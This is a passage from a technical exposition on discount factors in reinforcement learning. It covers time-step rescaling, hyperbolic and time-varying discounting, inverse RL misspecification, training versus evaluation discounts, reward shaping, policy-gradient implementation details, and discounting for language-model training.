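*Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses this rule and also multiplies each reward by the step length δ, because its rewards are rates per unit of time. Going from 10 to 50 decisions a second divides δ by five, so a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998.

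Both corrections can matter. Suppose a robot can stop for a reward of 0, or drive for five seconds with a reward of −1 per second and then receive 10. At ten decisions a second, the reward for driving is −0.1 per step, and with γ = 0.99 the trip is worth 2.10. The table shows what happens at 50 decisions a second.

| γ per step | Cost per step | Value of the trip | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
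| 0.99 (unchanged) | 0.1 (unchanged) | −8.38 | stop |
| 0.99 (unchanged) | 0.02 | −1.03 | stop |
| 0.998 | 0.1 (unchanged) | −13.62 | stop |
| 0.998 | 0.02 | 2.12 | drive |

The robot makes the trip only if the designer rescales both numbers. The reward of 10 stays the same because it arrives once, however short the steps are.

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) treats rescaling γ as a minimum for a fair test. The experiments include versions of standard algorithms that keep rewards and learning rates the same at every step length, but even these rescale γ to prevent "unfair shortsightedness".

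*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) uses a linear rule instead, γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between decisions and T is the desired horizon. This keeps the effective horizon at exactly T. With Δt = 10 and T = 100, γ is 0.9. The linear and power rules nearly agree for short steps but differ for long ones. If Δt rises to 50, the linear rule gives 0.5, while the power rule gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A reward 100 time units away has a weight of about 0.35 when Δt is 10. When Δt is 50, the power rule keeps that weight, while the linear rule lowers it to 0.25. The power rule is therefore better for a designer who cares about the trade-off between particular rewards.

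Short steps still have a drawback after rescaling. According to the engine study, a shorter interval fits more actions into the same amount of time, which makes it harder to learn which of them earned a reward.

*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a small inconsistency in the usual return, which gives the first reward full weight even though it arrives one step after the decision. Discounting from the first reward onward corrects this. When γ is constant, the correction multiplies every return by the same number and changes no preference, but the choice of when to start discounting can matter if γ varies.

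### When the agent changes its mind

A constant γ makes an agent stick to its plans. Other ways of discounting may not, which makes it unclear what the agent's objective is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits on the step after gives 30. The agent can also go home for a reward of 0, either at the start or after buying. It discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

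At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent now prefers to go home and gets nothing for the membership fee.

No constant γ makes an agent buy and then not exercise. Buying at the start is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.590, while exercising after the purchase is worthwhile if −16 + 30γ is positive, which only requires γ above 0.533.

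An agent can act on hyperbolic preferences in at least three reasonable ways, which Skalse and Abate call "resolute", "naïve" and "sophisticated" policies. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys and exercises. A naïve agent picks the best plan afresh at every step, so it buys and then goes home. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home later, so it never buys. With a constant γ, all three policies are the same as the ordinary optimal policy.

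If weights depend only on the delay from the present, exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. But weights can also depend on the time step at which a reward arrives. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at step k has the same weight whatever the current step is, so plans stay consistent no matter which weights are chosen. In the gym example, the last two rewards would keep their weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so exercising would still be worth −8 + 10 = 2 after the purchase. However, the agent's horizon may change with age. With weights of 1/t², the horizon that holds 95% of the remaining weight is about 19 times the agent's current age.

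Hyperbolic discounting can be a sensible response to an unknown risk of stopping. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1998 result by Peter Sozou. A constant, known risk gives exponential discounting. If the agent doesn't know the risk, and its beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging over those beliefs gives a reward at delay t a weight of exactly 1/(1 + kt).

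This alone doesn't justify going home from the gym. Surviving one step is evidence that the risk is lower than the agent first estimated. With k = 1, its average estimate of the risk falls from 1 to 1/2, and a reward one step away then has a weight of 2/3. Exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent keeps to its plan. It reverses its preference only if it ignores this evidence and starts again from k = 1.

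### A discount factor that changes with time

Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study a different source of reversals. At each step, their agent discounts exponentially with a single γ, but that γ changes over time. For example, the agent might choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0 it uses γ = 0.95, so the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its γ has dropped to 0.75, so the rewards are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it prefers the 100.

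The switch point for these two offers is 100/110, or about 0.909, and the agent's γ has crossed it. A hyperbolic agent, by contrast, uses the same discount curve throughout its life, and its preference changes because the rewards get closer. Both kinds of model can describe the experiments Gan and colleagues cite, in which people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

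Gan and colleagues treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, who knows the later players' discount factors but can't control them. A solution is a set of choices in which no player gains by choosing differently, given what the later players will do. This can produce actions that wouldn't be optimal under any of the players' discount factors if that factor were held constant. In one of their examples, the first player has γ = 0.1 and all later players have γ = 0.8. An agent with a constant γ of 0.1 would stay in the starting state, and one with a constant γ of 0.8 would move to a second state. The first player instead takes an immediate reward of 4 and moves to a third state that gives 3 per step forever, because it knows that if it stayed, the next player would leave the starting state by a move that earns nothing.

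Such a solution always exists, but finding one is much harder than solving an ordinary problem. Even deciding whether some solution begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) notes that a problem can have several solutions with different utilities, and gives this as another reason to choose weights that keep plans consistent. That seems right for a designer who is free to choose the weights, but someone who wants to model people doesn't have that choice.

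### Inferring rewards with the wrong discount factor

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from observed behavior, using an assumed model of how the behavior follows from rewards. That model includes a discount factor, γ. Suppose someone takes a reward of 1 now instead of a reward R ten steps later. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that R is at most 1.11. If the person's discount factor is really 0.9, R could be as high as 2.87, and the observer would mistake impatience for a lack of interest in the later reward.

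Assuming the wrong γ when inferring rewards from a person's behavior needn't matter for imitation. If the observer finds rewards that explain the behavior at the assumed γ, an agent trained on them with the same γ in the same environment will reproduce that behavior. The error matters when someone uses the rewards in a new environment, with a different γ, or as a description of what the person cares about.

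More data doesn't necessarily fix the errors caused by assuming the wrong γ. Potential-based shaping assigns a numerical potential Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an observer can't tell from behavior which potentials the person's rewards include. But the policy is only guaranteed to stay the same if the formula uses the person's own γ. If the person's γ is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, the observer can't rule out an added term of 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the harmless shaping term for 0.99 minus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in one state, the inferred rewards contain a penalty of 10 for entering that state that the person never had, and the data don't limit how large Φ can be.

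Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a general way to measure such errors. They use a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Subtracting one function from the other would not work, because two almost equal functions can rank policies in opposite order. A model of behavior is robust to a given mistake if the inferred rewards are guaranteed to lie within a chosen distance of the true ones.

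*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that models of behavior in which reward shaping leaves behavior unchanged are not robust to any error in the discount factor γ, and that a small error in γ does not guarantee a small error in the inferred rewards. These results cover two of the most common models, including Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes better actions more often but not always.

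In their 2025 paper on hyperbolic discounting, Skalse and Abate find a related problem even when the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. They consider Boltzmann versions of the resolute, naïve and sophisticated policies in tasks that must end. Suppose the observer wants to use the inferred rewards to find the best policy for an agent with a constant γ. Unless that γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, some other reward function explains the behavior equally well but leads to a different best policy. This holds for every true reward function and in nearly every environment, even with unlimited data. For a person who discounts hyperbolically with weights 1/(1 + kt), the only γ the theorem doesn't cover is 1/(1 + k), and a companion theorem shows that the same problem arises for that γ in some environments.

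These worst-case results show that the data allow a badly wrong answer, but an algorithm won't necessarily pick one, and an observer who already knows something about the rewards can rule out many candidates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a more hopeful case, in which several experts share the same rewards but have different, unknown discount factors. In its intensive care example, a doctor who takes patients off a ventilator more aggressively may have the same rewards as a colleague but a lower γ.

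For one standard model, they show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function explains the experts' behavior, which exposes the mistake, or exactly one does (up to an added constant), and it may be the wrong one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any explanation, so they could often recover both the rewards and the discount factors. Their algorithms search over the two together. A naive version of one method failed because it could give several experts the same discount factor even though their policies differed.

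The approach relies on the experts having the same rewards. If the two doctors also disagree about how bad a failed attempt is, the algorithm may attribute that disagreement to a difference in patience.

### When a simpler model of a person is enough

Moore and colleagues ask whether a program that helps people has to model them as discounting hyperbolically. In their setting, an app encourages someone who discounts hyperbolically to do physical therapy instead of watching television. The app can remind the person of their long-term goal, which temporarily makes them more far-sighted. If it misses a reminder they need, they don't reach the goal, while an unnecessary reminder only annoys them.

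They replace the hyperbolic curve with a constant discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + k), which matches the curve over the first step and falls below it afterwards. The modeled person is therefore never more patient than the real one. With k = 1, γ is 0.5. Suppose the distraction is worth 0.4 and available at once, while the goal is worth 1 and two steps away. The real person values the goal at 1/3 and the modeled person values it at 1/4, so both choose the distraction and the app sends a reminder. If the distraction is worth only 0.3, the real person chooses the goal but the modeled person still chooses the distraction, so the app sends an unnecessary reminder.

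Moore and colleagues prove that this γ never leads to a missed reminder, provided that the outcome of each move is certain, there are no penalties along the way, and the app assumes that reminders are fully effective. An older approximation, γ = e^(−k), has the same guarantee but is always lower, so it causes more unnecessary reminders. In the example, it would be about 0.37, so the app would step in for any distraction worth more than 0.14.

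They then tested the models on simulated people in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states, without most of these assumptions. When the app knew how the environment worked, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as it would have with perfect knowledge of the person. When it had to learn how the environment worked from experience, it earned more reward with the constant γ, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately overall, but its remaining errors led to more missed reminders. It also needed several orders of magnitude more computation.

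The simple model did worse than the older approximation for people who were already far-sighted, and its advantage over learning γ from data shrank as the goal got further away. The app also needs a value for k, which psychologists estimate with questionnaires about money.

The comparison covers only one kind of decision, whether to send a reminder, in which it is safe to underestimate someone's patience. It also leaves out preference reversal, because the simulated people don't revise their plans. An app that helps people commit in advance, for example by booking a session that is hard to cancel, would need to predict when they will change their minds, which a model with a constant γ can't do.

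## Training with a shorter horizon than the one that matters

Designers often train an agent with a lower discount factor γ (the training discount) than the one they use to judge the result (the evaluation discount). For example, a designer who cares about the total reward of an episode has an evaluation discount of 1, but may still train the agent at 0.99.

*XQCfD* (2026), a method that uses earlier data and policies to speed up learning, sets the training discount so that the effective horizon is one fifth of the episode length, with γ kept between 0.95 and 0.995. For a 500-step episode, γ is 0.99, so the final rewards have almost no weight at the first step.

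A lower training discount factor speeds up value iteration and similar methods, and it also makes the estimates less noisy. If each reward has independent noise with variance σ², the return has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5.3σ² at γ = 0.9 and 50.3σ² at γ = 0.99. An agent that averages observed returns needs about 9.5 times as many samples at γ = 0.99 for the same precision. *AdaGamma* (2026) notes that large discount factors need reliable long-range estimates, which are hard to get from noisy or sparse data.

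Training with a lower discount factor can also reduce overfitting, which happens when an agent plans around chance patterns in its data that don't hold in the real environment.

### A wrong objective or poor learning

An agent trained at a low γ can disappoint its designer because it has the wrong objective or because it has learned badly. Let πₑ be the best policy at the evaluation discount, πₜ the best policy at the training discount and π the policy that the agent actually learned. With all values computed at the evaluation discount:

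V(πₑ) − V(π) = [V(πₑ) − V(πₜ)] + [V(πₜ) − V(π)]

The first bracket is the loss from the objective, which training cannot remove. The second is the loss from learning, which more data or a better algorithm can reduce.

If a designer wants the highest reward per step, setting γ = 0.8 gives the agent the wrong objective, because it makes the printer loop optimal. At γ = 0.9 the mail loop is optimal, so an agent that still runs the printer loop has failed to learn the optimal policy.

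The loss from learning can even be negative. If the agent trained at γ = 0.8 takes the mail loop by mistake, it does better by the designer's measure than if it had made no mistake.

A designer who knows the environment exactly can compute πₜ and measure both losses. Otherwise, the designer can run two partial tests. One is to train on more data, which should reduce the loss from learning but not the loss from the objective. The other is to train with the evaluation discount, which removes the loss from the objective, so any shortfall comes from the learning algorithm or from what the agent can represent.

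### A bound with two terms

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans as if the estimates were exact. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss at the evaluation discount γₑ is at most:

(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) · r_max + 2r_max/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

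Here γ is the training discount, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of samples in the data for each state-action pair. N is the number of policies that are optimal at γ for at least one set of transition probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that they lie between 0 and r_max.

The term before the plus sign covers the loss from the shorter horizon. It equals r_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it grows as the training discount falls. For an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a training discount of 0.9, it is:

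0.09/(0.01 × 0.1) · r_max = 90r_max

No policy can have a value above 100r_max at γ = 0.99, so in the worst case the theorem allows, training with the shorter horizon would lose nearly all of the possible value. In the choice between the two loops, however, the mail loop is optimal at both 0.9 and 0.99, so the agent loses nothing by training at 0.9.

The other term covers errors in the estimated model, and it shrinks as the training discount factor falls. For a fixed amount of data, it grows with the square of the effective horizon, so it is 100 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. Reducing it to its size at γ = 0.9 takes 10,000 times as much data.

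The best compromise therefore depends on the amount of data. Suppose a problem has ten states and two actions, N is at its maximum of 1,024, and δ is 5%. With 1,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 3 steps. With 100,000 samples, it is lowest at about 30 steps. At those horizons, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 98.5r_max and 85r_max, respectively, out of a possible 100r_max. It explains why more data favors a longer horizon, but it's far too loose to use for choosing γ.

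### Why a short horizon reduces overfitting

N measures how much the data can influence the choice of policy. At γ = 0, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever state it leads to. If no actions tie, only one policy can be optimal, and errors in the estimated transitions can't change it. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the set of possibly optimal ones. Unless every state offers the same highest reward, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies when γ is close enough to 1. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

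The proof that the set only grows uses a slowed-down copy of the environment. Suppose a policy is optimal in the original environment at γ = 0.9. In the copy, each action leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.909 and otherwise works as before. Every policy's value in the copy at γ = 0.99 is then ten times its value in the original at γ = 0.9. The policies therefore rank the same way, and the original optimal policy is also optimal in the copy at γ = 0.99.

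Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states, and the evaluation discount was 0.99. The agent learned from 5 to 50 short runs of ten random actions each. Intermediate training discounts worked better than very low or very high ones, and the best training discount rose with the amount of data. On average, the best one stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, so the agent performed worse when trained at the evaluation discount of 0.99.

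Short-sighted agents do well on these problems because each action sends the agent at random to one of half the states, so its effects fade quickly and looking far ahead gains little. A training discount of 0.5 would do badly in the coin game or the corridor with rising costs. For agents with accurate models, Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* bounds the loss from a short horizon in terms of features of the rewards and transitions.

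An agent with an accurate model can also benefit from a short horizon if it has too little time to use the model fully. In the 2015 paper, a search program with a correct simulator did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead. The best number of steps increased as the simulated runs per decision rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the training discount by cross-validation. The designer splits the data into parts, plans on most of them with each candidate γ, and uses the evaluation discount to score the resulting policies on the part left out. In their tests, no fixed γ was best at every data size, but cross-validation came close to the best one at each size. A small held-out part can still give misleading scores, because chance makes an estimated environment look more predictable than it is, which makes short-sighted policies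 score better than they should.

### Discounting as regularization

Regularization is any change to a learning method that keeps it from fitting noise, often by penalizing extreme estimates. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a specific penalty of this kind.

Their result concerns temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of a state after every step:

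V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate. Now suppose the algorithm uses the higher evaluation discount γₑ, multiplies every reward by γₑ/γ, multiplies the learning rate by γ/γₑ and adds a penalty of λV(s)² with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). The update becomes:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(γ/γₑ)[(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s)]

Since 1 + 2λ = γₑ/γ, multiplying out the brackets gives the original update. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 is therefore the same as training at 0.99 with rewards 10% larger and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value estimate.

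The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero, so a few lucky rewards have less influence. It applies each time the agent visits a state, so it does little for rarely visited states, where the estimates are worst. Amit and colleagues therefore predicted that a lower γ would help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and their grid-world experiments confirmed it. A lower γ helped more when the agent moved slowly between regions, because a short run is then less representative of the whole grid.

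In another experiment, the agent alternated between collecting eight short runs and improving its policy. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, its average loss was 58 when it also trained at 0.99 and 52 when it trained at 0.81. Keeping the training discount at 0.99 but adding a penalty on parameter size reduced the loss to about 50, and combining the penalty with a lower training discount reduced it to 47. A designer who needs regularization can therefore use methods other than a shorter horizon.

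Amit and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots and judged them by total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, training discounts around 0.99 worked best. With 100,000 steps, the best discount for a four-legged robot was 0.8, an effective horizon of five steps. Results varied widely between robots, so they recommend searching over γ for each task and amount of data.

Designers normally weaken a regularization penalty as data accumulate, but a low γ used as a regularizer does not weaken if it stays fixed. With unlimited data, the loss from estimation error disappears, but the loss from optimizing the wrong objective remains.

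### Scattered rewards in a grid world

The best training discount also depends on where the rewards are. Samiei and colleagues placed 40 rewards of 1 in two clusters at opposite ends of a grid. They trained agents with effective horizons that doubled from 2 to 512 steps, and one with γ = 1, and averaged the results over ten runs. A horizon of 16 steps worked best when the rewards lay close together, and 32 steps worked best when they were more spread out. Fewer rewards per cluster also favored longer horizons.

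They then compared three tasks, with these results:

| Task | Rewards | Best effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reaching a goal | 40 at the goal, −0.1 for each of 40 lava cells | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | 36 for a jackpot with a time limit, 0.5 for each of eight items | 128 steps |

The main measure was the total reward of an episode, so the agent with γ = 1 had exactly the right objective. It was still among the worst in the goal task, and horizons longer than 32 steps did worse in foraging. The poor results at γ = 1 must therefore come from learning. One likely cause is that the agent's table of values recorded only its position and direction, not which items it had already collected. A full patch and an empty one therefore shared the same entry, and the difference between them mattered more the further ahead the agent looked.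 The poor results at a horizon of 2 steps could come from a wrong objective, bad learning, or both.

Samiei and colleagues avoided choosing a single γ by training a separate set of value estimates for each discount factor and using a small network to weight the sets in each state. They switched the task every 4,000 episodes. The agent's total reward stayed between 36 and 40 in all ten runs, about the same as the reward from the best single discount factor for each task. The agent always learned to reach the jackpot but was less reliable at collecting the small items afterwards.

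The network did not always find the best horizon. In five runs of the four-room task, it favored worse discount factors. The experimenters also helped the agent handle the switches between tasks by resetting its exploration and learning rates each time and choosing a different learning rate for each task. The result shows that a mixture can replace a search over γ, but not yet that it can adapt to an unannounced change.

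### Tuning a genetic algorithm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to control a genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by repeatedly altering and combining candidates. The genetic algorithm had to find a string of n bits, and at each step the agent chose how many candidates to test. Its reward was the improvement in the best score minus the number of candidates tested. The designer wanted as few tests as possible over the whole run, so the evaluation discount was 1.

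The study compared two methods that use neural networks. Double deep Q-networks (DDQN) are a form of Q-learning, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The table gives the running time of the best policies for n = 300, divided by n, so lower is better. A policy derived from theory scores 6.28, and the best known policy scores 5.75.

| γ | DDQN, plain reward | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, scaled reward |
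|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.12 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.04 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 7.84 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.19 |

With the plain reward, DDQN did much better at γ close to 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the runs. Even for n = 100, a good policy takes about 150 steps, which is longer than the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. If they are right, the low-γ agents had the wrong objective.

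The results with the shifted reward complicate that explanation. When the experimenters subtracted a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration as step costs do, DDQN reached 5.99 at γ = 0.99, slightly better than with the plain reward at γ = 1. So a horizon of 100 steps doesn't rule out a good policy, and at least part of the earlier failure may have been due to poor exploration.

But the shift also changes the objective. Each run ends when the algorithm finds the string, so subtracting a constant penalizes every extra step, as in the tasks with costs on the way to a goal. This penalty could offset some of the short-sightedness at γ = 0.99. It could also explain why the shifted reward did worse at γ = 1, where the plain reward already matched the designer's goal. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that unstable learning caused the worse result, though the network's updates leveled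 off in size at γ = 1 instead of exploding as they had expected. Solving the task exactly at γ = 0.99, with and without the shift, would show how much each explanation contributes.

PPO's failure is easier to classify. Dividing the reward by n changes no preference, so PPO had the right objective at γ = 1. Its best policy still scored 8.19, so the problem was learning. Returns for runs of the same length had a variance of about 20 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 the variance grew steeply with run length. An automated search over seven settings, including γ, made PPO's training steadier but did not improve its policies on the larger problems.

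### Planners that know the environment

An experiment without learning can isolate the effect of the objective. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) compared planners that knew all probabilities and rewards in advance but had to find out a hidden fact. In one task, the planner could choose one of four options. One option gave a reward of 10, and the others gave 1. Before choosing, the planner could inspect options with 80% accuracy, but each inspection reduced its reward by 0.5. One planner maximized reward alone, while the other also received a bonus for reducing its uncertainty.

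| γ | Inspections with bonus | Success with bonus | Inspections without bonus | Success without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 59% | 2.1 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 60% | 2.1 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 86% | 2.4 | 64% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 86% | 3.5 | 70% |

The bonus made the planner inspect more and choose correctly far more often at γ = 0.99 and above, but the advantage disappeared at 0.95 and below. A medical diagnosis task showed a similar pattern, with a gain of 7 to 8 percentage points at the two higher values of γ and almost none at the lower ones. In a third task, where a wrong choice carried a penalty of 100, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. Cooper and Velasquez describe performance as robust across these discount factors in the main text, but their appendix results contradict this for two of the three tasks.

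In the first task, the loss from delay explains the change better than a shortened horizon does. Postponing a reward of 10 by one step lowers the return by 0.5 at γ = 0.95, as much as the inspection itself does, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99. Cooper and Velasquez explain the change by saying that discounting cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations needed. That can't be quite right, because the horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps and the planner needs about five inspections.

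Since the planners knew the environment, bad estimates can't explain the difference. They weren't perfectly optimal, because they searched only two or three steps ahead, but the search depth was the same at every γ. This makes the experiment the clearest of the three recent ones on how the objective alone affects behavior.

### Rewards that make up for a short horizon

A designer who has to train with a low γ can change the rewards to compensate. One tool is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel in pairs along any run:

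[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. (This requires a bounded potential and γ below 1, or a task that ends in a state with potential 0.)

This guarantee is a drawback for a short-sighted agent, because a shaping term that uses the agent's own low γ leaves it just as short-sighted. At γ = 0, the added term is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action. To make up for the short horizon, the shaping term has to use the evaluation discount γₑ instead.

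Suppose the potential is V\*, the value of each state under the best policy at γₑ. The expected shaped reward for action a in state s is then:

R(s, a) + γₑ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

By the Bellman equation, this reward is 0 if a is an optimal action and negative otherwise. An agent with γ = 0 picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it acts optimally at γₑ. The same holds for any training discount below 1, since the best policy receives 0 at every step and any suboptimal action receives less.

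In Exercise 3.22 with γₑ = 0.9, V\* is 9.47 in the top state, 8.53 after going left and 10.53 after going right. The shaped reward for going left is 1 + 0.9 × 8.53 − 9.47 = −0.8, and for going right it is 0 + 0.9 × 10.53 − 9.47 = 0. An agent that counts only the next reward now goes right, although with the original rewards it would go left.

As with Pitis's formula for rewards at γ = 0, though, a designer who knows V\* has already solved the problem.

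An approximate potential can still be useful. If Φ is wrong by at most ε in every state, an agent with γ = 0 misjudges the difference between two actions by at most 2γₑε. In Exercise 3.22 the difference is 0.8, so any potential accurate to within 0.44 makes the agent go right. Designers can estimate Φ from a simpler version of the task or from the distance to a goal. A person who approves or disapproves of each action can supply similar foresight. But small errors add up over a long horizon, and the total loss can reach 2γₑε/(1 − γₑ), which is 198 for ε = 1 and γₑ = 0.99.

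In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) propose an algorithm that learns a substitute reward, so the designer doesn't have to provide one. The agent plans over a short horizon with this reward, with the aim of behaving optimally for the original task's total reward. They prove that a suitable substitute exists, and their method improved long-run returns in simulated control tasks. Its advantage is that the value estimates, which tend to become unstable at high γ, can keep a short horizon. The algorithm must still learn about distant consequences and include that information in the substitute reward.

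### A missing factor in policy-gradient code

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that increases its return. For the discounted return from the start of a run, the correct direction is the expected value of:

Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Q is the discounted value of the action, and ψ is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. The discount factor appears twice. Inside Q, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action, while the outer γᵗ reduces the weight of actions the agent takes late in the run.

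Common policy gradient code leaves out the outer factor γ^t because, at γ = 0.99, it would give an action at step 500 a weight of less than 0.01, and the agent would learn almost nothing about late states. Without this factor, the update no longer follows the gradient of the discounted return. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the update need not be the gradient of any function.

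The proof uses a task with two decisions, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it makes the right choice both times. Let p and q be the probabilities of the right choice at the first and second decisions. The true discounted return is γpq. Without the outer factor, the update for the first decision still treats the reward as one step away, so it follows the slope of γpq with respect to p, which is γq. The update for the second treats the reward as immediate, so it follows the slope of pq with respect to q, which is p. If both were slopes of the same smooth function, differentiating the first by q and the second by p would give the same result. They give γ and 1, so no such function exists when γ is below 1.

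The agent still learns the right choices in that example, but in another the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has γ = 0 and must choose A with the same probability in every state. At the first step, action A gives 1 and action B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 followed by 100, while B gives 2 followed by −100. Always choosing A is better than always choosing B both for the immediate reward and for the total, which is 99 for A and −99 for B.

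With the outer factor, only the first step would count at γ = 0, and the agent would learn to choose A. Without it, both steps count equally. B looks better by 4 at the second step, which outweighs A's advantage of 2 at the first, so the agent learns to choose B everywhere. Nota and Thomas add that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 and above if the task is long enough.

The harm in this example comes from sharing parameters between states. If each state has its own parameters, leaving out γᵗ changes the size of each state's update but not its direction, and the switch points in the small examples still apply. Neural networks share parameters between states, so they don't have this protection.

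Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omit the outer factor, but only one of the accompanying papers mentions it. In an October 2026 revision, they stress that the theorem covers the basic update and not every complete algorithm, since many algorithms also reuse old data or modify the update in other ways. The methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why they do.

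*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update, which omits the factor γ^t that would give later actions less weight, as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. On this view, γ is only a training discount and the evaluation discount is 1, so the omission is sensible because late actions matter as much to the total as early ones. The updates with and without the factor are the same at γ = 1. With any lower γ, such as 0.99, a designer can't assume from the code that the agent is maximizing the return discounted at that γ.

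## Discounting in the training of language models

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The reward usually comes once, at the end. For example, a math answer might earn 1 if a checking program accepts it and 0 otherwise.

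Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. An undiscounted sum is valid here because answers have a maximum length. With a single reward R at the end, the return from every token is R, however long the answer is. With γ below 1, the return from a token with n more tokens to come is γⁿR, so a correct answer is worth less if it is longer, and discounting mainly encourages the model to finish sooner.

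### Tokens and turns

A language model agent that uses tools works in turns. In each turn, the model writes text, such as a search query or code, and then reads the result. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of training environments for such agents, describes three choices for what counts as one action: a single token, the whole response in a turn, or the whole interaction. The discount applies once per action, so the same γ can shrink a later reward by very different amounts depending on this choice.

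At γ = 0.99 per turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps 82% of its weight. With the same γ per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away (a page or two of text) keeps only about 0.004%. To keep 90% of the weight over 1,000 tokens, γ has to be about 0.9999 per token.

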